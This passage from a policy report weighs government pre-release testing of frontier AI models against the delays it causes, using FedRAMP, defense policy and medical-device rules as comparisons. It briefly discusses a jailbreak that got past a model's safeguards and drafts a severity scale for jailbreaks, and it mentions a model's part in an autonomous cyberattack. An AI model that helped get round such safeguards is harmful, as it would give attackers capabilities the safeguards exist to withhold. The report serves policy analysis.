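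The company then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks. The new filter still stops harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic did not publish how much more often, so it is hard to compare this drawback with the benefit of blocking a technique that may have been little use to an attacker.

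### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before release.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had previewed the model with officials for a month before the launch. The company had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve each customer. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but they could not explain how the White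 House made its choices.

OpenAI said it restricted the release at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users. The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites a report that the White House had cleared the release after technical tests and talks with executives. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

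### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August and presented it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the administration decided not to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether developers could still share models with other governments, a question in which the UK's AI Security Institute has a direct interest.

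People briefed on the framework have described parts of it. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering adding them.

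The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the open models and may refuse to take part, but that is no reason to exempt American companies.

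### Whether testing caused the delays

On the published facts, the Amazon report, rather than pre-release testing, triggered Anthropic's withdrawal. The report reached the government after the model had gone on sale. Anthropic says that US officials, the UK institute, private testers and its own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. It isn't public whether these testers missed the technique in the Amazon report or saw it and thought it minor.

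Testing may have helped end the withdrawal. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the new filter may have done more to reassure officials than to improve security. But this inference relies on Anthropic's account alone. The government may have had evidence that Anthropic never saw, and CAISI has reason to study a jailbreak even if its immediate effects are small.

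The cause of the GPT-5.6 delay is less clear. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials wanted time for intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile users got access. That is a reason to run tests, but it does not show that the model had failed one. Officials were still designing the framework, so they may have spent some of the 13 days deciding what the process should be. The public record does not show how long the tests took.

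Both companies had worked with the government for weeks before launching, and both were interrupted anyway. An unexpected interruption could be worse for a developer than a fixed wait of the same length, because the developer could tell customers about a 30-day review in advance but could not have warned them about a letter that arrived on a Friday afternoon.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. It might score higher on ease of use, since by Anthropic's description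 it largely consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so officials should test it on past cases before they rely on it.

### Early warning or licensing?

Supporters of pre-release testing value the early warning, and the head start it gives defenders may matter as much as the test results. For example, a new model might be able to find a flaw in software that hospitals use, and the hospitals might need 20 days to install a repair. If trusted partners get the model 30 days before the public, the flaw can be fixed before criminals can use the model to find it. The head start helps even if the government's own tests find nothing surprising.

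Industry groups also wanted one expert body to deal with. When CAISI announced its May agreements, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right part of government to handle voluntary evaluation. But companies have not had a single point of contact. Anthropic says that in ten weeks it dealt with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. The same two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and the executive order gives the key decision to the NSA.

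Critics object that the government has built a licensing system without the usual safeguards. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and can be challenged in court. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the idea of "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's policy. Semafor also reports concern that firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

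The administration responds that everything is voluntary, which is true of the order's text. But a company deciding in late June whether to refuse a request would have known that Commerce had just taken a competitor's models off the market. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic case affects companies' willingness to comply.

It makes sense to keep the benchmark's questions secret, because a developer that had them could train its model to score just below the threshold. Officials could still publish who is covered, how long a review takes, what happens after a bad result and how to appeal.

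Other critics think the scheme is too weak. The Congressional Research Service points out that it will have gaps if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details of the best models on federal computer systems would give attackers a new target. These criticisms are compatible with the complaint about licensing, because a company can face an unpredictable demand one month and avoid testing altogether the next.

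### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the order's basic design. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors, with MITRE's national security centre among the candidates. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

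Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This seems the easier change, and it would have helped in June, when OpenAI could not tell its customers why some were on the list and others were not. A power company left out of early access faces the same attackers as one that gets it, but has less time to prepare.

The assessors would add time, which Liu considers manageable because the research centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. That is plausible if they mainly check the benchmark, which they could do between launches. If they had to examine each model, their work would take up part of the 30 days, and several models could need examining at once. The centres are also more independent of developers than of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the ones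 Liu names. They could catch technical errors but might be reluctant to say that their sponsor had set the threshold in the wrong place.

### Mandatory testing and the British objection

Congress could replace the voluntary scheme with a legal duty to submit models for testing. Anthropic supports a version of this in which a statute gives the government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, with the same rules for all frontier developers. Its dispute with the government was therefore more about how officials used their power than about whether they should have any.

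The UK's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that his main reason was the location of the leading developers. They are in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to their models if it required testing by law. "This is not something any one country could pass a law for," he said (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026).

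The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in November. It was concerned that there is no power to demand access to models, and that nothing guarantees action when the government and a company disagree about safety. But it accepted that most leading developers are outside the UK's legal reach, and it wants an international convention on AI safety as well as domestic law.

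Reynolds's argument depends on what a law would require. If every model had to pass a British test before anyone in Britain could use it, a developer might well launch elsewhere first. A duty to give the AI Security Institute a copy by the day of release would burden a developer much less, and a company seems less likely to give up the British market over it. The argument is also weak in the United States, where most of the companies are based.

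Voluntary cooperation doesn't secure access to models either. The June directive cut off every British user of Fable 5, though Britain had passed no law on AI testing. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October British ministers proposed adding to a cybersecurity bill a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This power would not require every model to be tested before release, and it would be difficult to use against a foreign company that refused to cooperate, which is the problem Reynolds raises.

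### What 30 days allows

The length of the review was negotiated. Tech Jack Solutions reports that an early draft of the order proposed a mandatory 90-day review and that AI companies wanted 14 days, though the White House has not confirmed the companies' position. Whether 30 days is enough depends on what takes time in each test.

| Test | What takes the time | Does it fit in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
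| Question sets and known attacks | Computing | Yes |
| Runs on an existing cyber range | Computing | Yes |
| Search for new jailbreaks | Skilled labour | In part |
| Repeated rounds of attack and repair | Testers' and developers' labour | One or two rounds |
| Building a new cyber range | Design and security work | No |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Recruitment and practical sessions | Only a very small one |
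| Study of growing over-reliance | Waiting for habits to form | No |

Automated tests are the easiest to fit in before release because testers can run many copies at once. The UK institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in only four days. Even 3,000 runs of about 15 hours each would fit in 30 days if the testers could afford to run 65 at a time.

Human labour is harder to speed up. A month has about 22 working days, or 176 hours for each tester. To match in one month the 5,000 hours that went into testing OpenAI's biological safeguards, a government would need about 29 full-time testers.

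Experiments with people take longest, because researchers have to recruit participants and wait while they learn and practise. An eight-week laboratory trial could fit in 90 days if researchers had already recruited the participants, but not in 30. A month is therefore a reasonable period for testing the cyber capabilities that the order covers, but much too short to measure how much a model would help novices in biology. To estimate that, officials would have to rely on trials of earlier models or on written tests.

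Frequent updates make the timetable harder to meet. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six weeks and the government uses all 30 days each time. The developer can keep that pace by working on the next model during the review, but users get each one 30 days late. If five developers did the same, the government would receive about 43 models a year, roughly as many as CAISI had evaluated in total by May 2026. On average, three or four would be under review at once.

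Officials could reduce the load by testing only major new models, but then a small update might bring a new ability that nobody had checked. The second version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that the first had not. Safeguards can change even faster than models. Anthropic replaced an important filter within three weeks in June, and says it will keep refining its filters to reduce false alarms. A filter that blocks fewer harmless requests may also let more dangerous ones through, so test results from before launch may be out of date a month later. CAISI's agreements allow it to test models again after release, which could catch such a change, but by then attackers would have access too.

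## The argument that assurance delays useful systems

The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, has made it policy to avoid losing the benefits of sound systems while they wait for approval. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy for his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. In it, he told senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). *Alignment* is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

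### The case for shorter testing

The argument starts with the benefits an agency loses while it reviews a system. If an AI tool would save staff 10,000 hours a month, an agency that spends six months reviewing it permanently loses 60,000 hours.

Approval also has fixed costs, which burden small firms most. A security assessment may cost a company much the same whether it sells to one agency or fifty. A firm that expects few government customers may decide not to apply, leaving agencies unable to use its product.

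Products keep changing while the government reviews them. According to FedRAMP (2025), the Business Software Alliance complained in 2023 that a US government review often took 12 to 18 months for a new cloud product and another 4 to 12 months for a significant change. A developer that released a model every six weeks would be at least eight versions ahead by the end of a 12-month review.

Military officials add that rivals will not wait. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, as quoted by ExecutiveGov.

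### When a test is worth the delay

A simple formula shows when these complaints are right. Testing a system before use is worthwhile if

*p* · *d* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *B* · *T* + *C*

where *p* is the chance that the system is harmful, *d* is the chance that the test catches a harmful system, and *H* is the harm it would do. *B* is the benefit a sound system brings each month, *T* is the length of the test in months, and *C* is what the test costs. The left side is the harm the test prevents on average. The right side is the benefit that users lose on average, plus the cost of the test.

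The formula assumes that the test never fails a sound system, that nobody benefits from the system during testing, and that catching a fault prevents all of the harm.

Suppose a hypothetical system for processing benefit claims has a 5% chance of being harmful, in which case it would do £400 million of damage. If sound, it would produce £2 million of value a month. A perfect test would prevent £20 million of damage on average (5% of £400 million). A three-month test would cost £0.5 million to run and £5.7 million in expected value lost to the delay (0.95 × £2 million × 3), or £6.2 million in total. The test is therefore worthwhile if it catches at least 31% of harmful systems (6.2 ÷ 20).

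| Length of test | Lost benefit plus cost of test | Minimum catch rate if the harm is £400m | Minimum catch rate if the harm is £4bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | £6.2m | 31% | 3% |
| 6 months | £11.9m | 60% | 6% |
| 12 months | £23.3m | Never worthwhile | 12% |

Even a perfect test stops being worthwhile after about ten months if £400 million is at stake, but a mediocre test that takes a year is well worth running if the amount is £4 billion.

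The complaint about small firms also holds up. If the harm and the monthly benefit were both 20 times smaller but the test still cost £0.5 million, a three-month test would have to catch 79% of harmful systems instead of 31%. The argument holds only if the harm shrinks along with the sales, and a small firm's product could still do enormous damage if its only customer were a power grid operator.

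### Changing the assumptions

Tests sometimes fail sound systems. Suppose this test wrongly fails one sound system in ten, and the agency loses £60 million in future benefits whenever it abandons one. That would add £5.7 million to the average cost, as much as three more months of testing would.

The other main assumption, that staff cannot use the system during the test, makes testing look worse than it is. If they could safely use it for half of its normal work, a 12-month test would cost £11.9 million instead of £23.3 million. The test would then be worthwhile if it caught 60% of harmful systems.

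Updates make testing less valuable. Suppose the developer replaces the model during the test, and half of the new version's harmful faults were not in the old one. Even a perfect test of the old version would miss that half. In the £400 million case, a six-month test could then never be worthwhile, but a three-month test still could be.

Waiting in a queue lengthens the delay without catching any problems. An agency with a six-month process should therefore find out how much of that time is spent on testing before deciding to test less.

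### How long US security approval takes

Agencies buy many AI services through the cloud, and the government has published some figures on how long cloud approval takes. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 so that agencies could share one security assessment of each cloud service. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, runs the program.

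Under the older process, which is still open, a provider usually finds an agency to sponsor it and hires an independent firm to test its security. The sponsor reviews the results and, if satisfied, issues its own authorisation to operate. FedRAMP then does a final review. Other agencies can reuse the assessment, but each has to authorise its own use of the service.

The times in the table come from FedRAMP. The costs come from *Cloud Security* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

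| Measure | Figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process for a new service, late 2024 | 2 to 3 years | Time spent looking for a sponsor |
| Final authorisation, late 2024 | Over 1 year, sometimes nearly 2 | Earlier preparation and testing |
| FedRAMP's own review, July 2025 | Under 5 weeks | The work of the provider, assessor and sponsor |
| Provider's cost, 2020 to 2022 | $300,000 to $3.7 million | Staff and contractors, in some estimates |
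| Sponsor's cost, 2020 to 2022 | Mostly $69,000 to $400,000 | Varies between agencies |

The cost figures are rough because only eight of the 13 providers GAO approached gave estimates, and they counted different things. One provider's estimate of about $367,000 covered only the independent assessor. A small business put its cost at $3 million, including staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. A large company could spread that amount over many contracts, but for a small one it could easily exceed the profit from its first few government customers.

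Much of the delay seems to have come from waiting that would not have helped anyone find a security flaw. Agencies told GAO that providers submitted incomplete documents and were slow to answer questions. Providers complained of slow reviews, and one waited several months for any news of its application. Others had to explain their product again when the official in charge changed. GAO did not measure how much time each problem took.

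A long review can also end without much assurance. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, report that FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High, a cloud service for sensitive government data, although reviewers said poor documentation left them unable to judge its overall security. ProPublica reports that the process lasted five years and that FedRAMP granted approval partly because it lacked the resources to continue. Microsoft says that it stands by its products and that they meet the requirements. In the formula, this is the worst combination, a very long delay with a low chance of catching a fault.

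### What the FedRAMP reforms changed

GSA (2025) says a new scheme, FedRAMP 20x, cut the time for an authorisation from over a year to about five weeks. This claim is misleading because the five weeks cover only FedRAMP's own review (FedRAMP, 2025). Also, 20x had by then approved only four services, in a pilot, while the older process had approved more than 100 that year.

FedRAMP's explanation is more convincing. Managers moved almost all its staff onto the backlog. The board also changed the purpose of the final review, so that reviewers made sure agencies had the information to judge a risk instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves. The programme approved 144 services in fiscal year 2025, up from fewer than 50 in an average year before.

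Moving staff onto the backlog shortened the queue, a clear gain. Narrowing the review was riskier because it may have reduced the chance of catching a fault as well as the delay. FedRAMP could test this by having experts re-examine a random sample of services reviewed before and after the change.

Former employees told ProPublica that FedRAMP is now "little more than a rubber stamp". ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to review products thoroughly, so they rely on assessors paid by the cloud companies. GSA replied that this creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that FedRAMP has stronger oversight than before. But FedRAMP had described hiring and keeping qualified staff as its biggest risk, which supports the critics' concern about resources.

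The 20x scheme changes the evidence as well as the timetable. Providers must now show measurable results, called Key Security Indicators, instead of writing long descriptions of their security. They also no longer need an agency sponsor. FedRAMP (2026) describes new certification classes that let a provider start with a smaller investment and do more as demand grows. These changes could help small firms in particular, since four of the providers GAO questioned had struggled to find a sponsor.

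People still have to interpret automated evidence. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says the work in the first pilot ranged from "extremely high quality" to "terribly confusing". According to FedRAMP, 12 of the pilot's 26 submissions had received approval when the phase ended.

The reform also took a long time. GSA announced 20x in March 2025, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set August 2026 as the opening date for full applications. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full process for Class C, the most common level and the closest to the old "moderate" rating. By early November, seven services had the entry-level Class A, and nearly 100 products had started the process. These numbers are too small to show how long a typical firm will take.

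For AI, the most important change may be to the rules on updates. Providers used to need approval for significant changes, which in practice meant waiting for a few overworked agency security teams. Under the new rules, they can notify their customers and go ahead. In 2025, FedRAMP first offered this to services approved under the older process.

New models can now reach agencies quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was available to agencies by 4 August 2026, less than four weeks after its general release, because it came through a ChatGPT service that already had approval (Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). One of the new models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier. An agency cannot learn how a new model will behave from a check on how the service protects data, so faster updates leave the agency with more to test for itself.

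FedRAMP expects providers to make up for lighter approval by fixing weaknesses quickly afterwards. Its director, Pete Waterman, said that companies unable to do this should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Some companies had objected that they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. The reform may therefore replace a large burden before approval with a smaller, ongoing one, which small firms could also find hard to meet.

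### Whether approval held back agencies' use of AI

In 2025 GAO asked 12 federal agencies about their problems with generative AI. Officials at GSA, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs said waiting for FedRAMP approval had delayed their purchases. Ten of the 12 agencies said existing federal policy might not fit generative AI or could hinder its use.

Agencies' use of generative AI still grew rapidly. The 11 agencies with published inventories listed 32 generative AI projects in 2023 and 282 in 2024, though some of these were only planned. 84 of the projects were at the first stage, and another 75 were still being bought or developed. The growth shows that the approval process did not stop agencies from adopting AI, but they might have adopted it faster without the wait.

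Approval was also only one of several obstacles. Eight agencies had trouble getting computing power or other technical resources, seven lacked funding, and six struggled to hire or train people. Approving a tool six months sooner brings no benefit in those months if the agency has no money to run it. Approval delays therefore do the most harm when an agency is otherwise ready to use the tool.

GAO found that nine agencies told the White House budget office they were using cloud services without FedRAMP approval in late 2022. They may have had good reasons, and officials at two agencies said that some of the services met special needs or were older than FedRAMP. Still, a slow process can push staff towards products that nobody has checked. That weakens both arguments, because the agency loses less benefit than the formula suggests and the test prevents less harm.

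### The Defense Department's preference for speed

Hegseth's strategy goes further than FedRAMP's reforms. He wants the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. He lists authorisations to operate, testing and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must remove. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

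In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Treating delay as a risk is reasonable, because a slow approval can leave troops with worse equipment, and an official who counts only the harm from faulty systems will test for too long. But the same reasoning also requires someone to estimate the harm from faulty systems. The strategy orders monthly reports on how fast AI systems reach users, along with measures of their use and effect on missions, but does not specifically ask for a count of failures.

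It also applies one judgement about risk to very different systems. One project gives AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Another develops AI agents for tasks that run from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Moving fast could easily be right for the first project and wrong for the second, because a mistake in a draft memo takes a few minutes to fix, while a mistake in an attack can kill the wrong people.

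The strategy does include a kind of testing. Hegseth wants operators to try new tools in the field and report back within days, so that developers can improve them quickly. This may find more problems in office software than laboratory testing would, but it works less well for rare failures, since a tool could perform well for months before the first serious one.

The department had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its operational test office, which checks weapons and other systems under realistic conditions, to cut its staff by about half, saying that some of its work was redundant. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, replied that such a small office might be unable to oversee important programmes properly. If the cuts removed only duplicated work, they saved time without weakening testing. Otherwise, the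 remaining staff have to take longer over each system or check it less thoroughly, and the 30-day target makes it hard to take longer.

Competition with other countries makes delay more costly, but it does not always favour speed. Suppose rivalry raised the monthly benefit in the invented example from £2 million to £20 million. A three-month test would then never be worthwhile with £400 million at stake, but with £4 billion at stake it would be worthwhile if it caught at least 29% of harmful systems. A rival that rushes a faulty system into service also suffers the consequences, so matching its pace is not always an advantage.

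### Whether assurance speeds adoption

Supporters of assurance reply that it brings useful systems into service sooner, because people adopt what they trust, and assurance helps them avoid expensive failures. MITRE, for example, presents its laboratory as a place where agencies learn enough about a system's risks to get the most value from it.

A long test would make up for its delay only if the trust it built noticeably increased use. In the example, users lose £6 million in benefit during a three-month test of a sound system. If people then used the system 10% more than they would have without the test, they would gain £0.2 million a month and take 30 months to make up the loss. Many AI models go out of date sooner than that. If the test raised use by 50%, they would make up the loss in six months.

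FedRAMP offers some evidence that shared assessment helps adoption. In April 2023 there were 300 approved cloud services, and the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorisations to use them, about five per service. Authorisations had risen by 60% in under four years. Without FedRAMP, each agency might have had to do its own full assessment.

But agencies have to use FedRAMP, so this growth does not show that they trusted the services more. An official label can increase adoption even when the testing behind it is weak. GCC High, for example, won approval and became available to more agencies without convincing its reviewers. FedRAMP has also said that its early 20x services are already widely used across government but, as Will notes, it admits that it lacks the data to show this.

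The claim about avoiding failures is more plausible but hard to measure. MITRE's advice to refine an AI microscope before clinical use may have spared hospitals a product that missed cancer cells under poor lighting, but it may also have delayed a helpful tool for some patients. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without knowing how the microscope would have performed in those hospitals.

A better study would compare similar agencies that receive the same tool, some with a full assurance report and some without. Researchers could record how many staff used the tool after a year, how often it failed, and how many agencies abandoned it. The best study of regulatory sandboxes has a similar gap because it did not measure speed.

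### Why people disagree about the same test

Much of the disagreement about testing comes from different beliefs about how likely a system is to be harmful. In the £400 million example, someone who puts the chance at 1% should reject a three-month test even if it is perfect, while someone who agrees on everything else but puts the chance at 10% should accept the test even if it catches only 15% of harmful systems. One system's safe record would not settle the argument, because a system with a 10% chance of being harmful will usually turn out to be fine.

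Past results could narrow the gap. If a testing institute published how many of its last 40 evaluations had found a serious fault, officials would have a starting point for estimating how likely the next system is to have one. They would still have to adjust that estimate for abilities that past models did not have.

People also disagree about the size of the harm, which depends heavily on whether someone can stop it. Suppose a faulty system does £4 million of damage a month, and the agency notices after two months and switches it off. The total harm is £8 million, so if the chance of this happening is 5%, the expected harm is £0.4 million. A £0.5 million test would not be worthwhile even if it took no time. The agency would do better to watch the system closely and keep the old process ready.

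This doesn't work for harm that nobody can undo, such as a leak of medical records or an attack on the wrong target. The formula is also a poor guide to the worst harms, because it treats a 5% chance of losing £400 million as equal to a certain loss of £20 million. A government can recover from losing £400 million, but averages are little help when a country could not recover from the possible loss. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, is cautious about the most powerful systems and wants people to understand and control them before turning to regulation, according to Harding (2026), in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*.

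Officials can also think a decision is easier to reverse than it is. In 2025 the US government arranged for agencies to buy ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. ProPublica compares these offers with free security upgrades that Microsoft gave agencies a few years earlier, after which switching to a competitor would have been slow and expensive. An agency that adopts a cheap AI tool as an experiment may likewise find a year later that its staff depend on it. The agency should work out who would do the work without the tool before it assumes it can switch the tool off.

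## Ways to keep assurance without long delays

For many systems, most of the harm from a long test is the benefit people lose while they wait. Governments can reduce that loss by testing low-risk systems less, letting people start using a system before testing ends, approving some updates in advance, sharing evidence and tools, or doing part of the checking after release. Each of these gives up some assurance, and how much depends on the system.

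### Matching the depth of testing to the possible harm

An agency can choose between a short and a long test by estimating how much harm a system could do. The invented benefit-claims system described earlier has a 5% chance of being harmful and is worth £2 million a month if sound. Suppose a two-week check costs £0.1 million and catches 20% of harmful systems, while a three-month test costs £0.5 million and catches 60%. The longer test costs about £5.2 million more, including the benefit lost during the delay, so it is the better choice only if a harmful system would do more than about £260 million of damage.

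Underestimating the possible harm can cost far more than the short check saves. If this system could actually do £4 billion of damage, choosing the short check would save £5.2 million but add £80 million of expected harm. When officials cannot rule out very large harm, they should choose the longer test.

UK medical-device law already sorts products by risk, but it relies heavily on what the manufacturer says the product is for. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises the work of an independent commission that the MHRA set up in 2025. The commission found that many manufacturers put their own AI products in Class I, the lowest risk class, and that some of these may need more oversight. HTN also notes that voice tools are not medical devices if they are meant only to transcribe or summarise conversations for a clinician to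 review. Depending on its stated purpose, a note-taker such as TORTUS could therefore face no device rules, a declaration by its own maker or an independent assessment. According to the MHRA, experts advising the AI Airlock pointed out that nobody verifies the stated purpose when a Class I device enters the market. They suggested publishing it when the device is registered, which could help the public compare products.

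Deciding which systems need a long test also takes time. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) tried a draft impact assessment tool in 21 agencies, and users had to consult experts to complete it. Such an assessment is worthwhile if it lets enough systems skip a long test.

Testers can also save time by deciding in advance when to stop. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments* (2026) describes trials that the department tries to finish in a few weeks. Some early trials overran because staff had no clear measure of when to stop. Staff now begin by identifying the smallest meaningful test and setting measures of success. A small test can show whether a tool saves time, but it is unlikely to find a rare failure.

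### Limited use during testing

Staff can sometimes use a system for some tasks while testers are still evaluating it. If staff get a share *s* of the benefit during the test, the expected loss in the delay formula falls from (1 − *p*)·*B*·*T* to (1 − *p*)·(1 − *s*)·*B*·*T*.

Limited use also lets in some of the harm. Let *h* be the share of the harm that would happen during limited use, with the other symbols as before. Limited use is then better than making everyone wait if

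*s* · (1 − *p*) · *B* · *T* > *h* · *p* · *d* · *H*

The left side is the benefit gained early, and the right side is the harm that a full wait would have prevented. For the benefit-claims system, suppose a six-month test catches 60% of harmful systems and limited use gives staff half the benefit in the meantime. The early benefit is then worth £5.7 million. With £400 million at stake, limited use is better than a full wait if less than about 48% of the damage would happen during the test. With £4 billion at stake, the limit is just under 5%.

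Agencies should therefore look for tasks that bring much of the benefit and little of the harm. For example, an agency could let a claims system draft decisions for staff to check, but not let it stop anyone's payments.

The UK plans to let hospitals use new AI models under close supervision until evidence supports fuller authorisation. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed scheme to the "L-plates" on British learner drivers' cars. According to HTN, the first sites would be healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according to Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026), so it is too early to know how much sooner patients will benefit.

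Testers can learn things from limited use that they cannot learn in a laboratory, but a small release produces evidence slowly. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 uses without a serious error to show that such errors occur less than once in 1,000 uses. One hospital with 50 cases a day would reach that number in 60 days, and ten such hospitals would reach it in six. But if an error takes a month to show, the ten hospitals will have treated 15,000 patients before anyone can detect the first error, compared with 1,500 at a single hospital. When harms are slow to appear, it is therefore better to start with a small release, even though testing takes longer.

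The best-documented example with numbers is still Utah's prescription pilot, in which doctors reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Singapore's government and Google tried a similar idea with AI agents that operate computers. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes their sandbox, which lasted about four months and for which they chose three uses with different levels of risk, including automated quality checks for the government.

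### Predetermined change control plans

A quick first approval helps less if every update needs another one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, assesses a device at one point in time and generally expects a new submission for later changes, according to Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer can avoid new submissions for changes listed in a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA, a 2022 law confirmed that changes consistent with an approved plan need no supplemental application.

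In the three main parts of an American plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, says how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their effects. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not let a manufacturer add new intended uses, replace the model freely or leave the device to learn by itself.

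*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The developers made the update under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the old one for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share without the disease that it clears). The developers used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

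The fixed targets stop overall accuracy from slipping a little with every update. The check on groups is weaker because it compares each version only with the one before. If the check allowed each update to be one percentage point worse for a group, five updates could add up to a five-point drop without any of them failing. Comparing each version with the original as well would prevent this.

With a plan, a firm avoids one review for each update the plan covers. If a review took four months and the firm made three covered updates, it would avoid up to a year of waiting, minus the time it spent writing the plan. But the regulator does not examine each new version before it reaches patients, and has to trust the firm to run the agreed tests honestly.

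Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the test method, the expected effects and how the firm would notify users. The researchers call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are unknown. One barrier may be that firms cannot predict their updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that plans cover only changes a firm can foresee when it applies, which is often impossible for the most innovative products.

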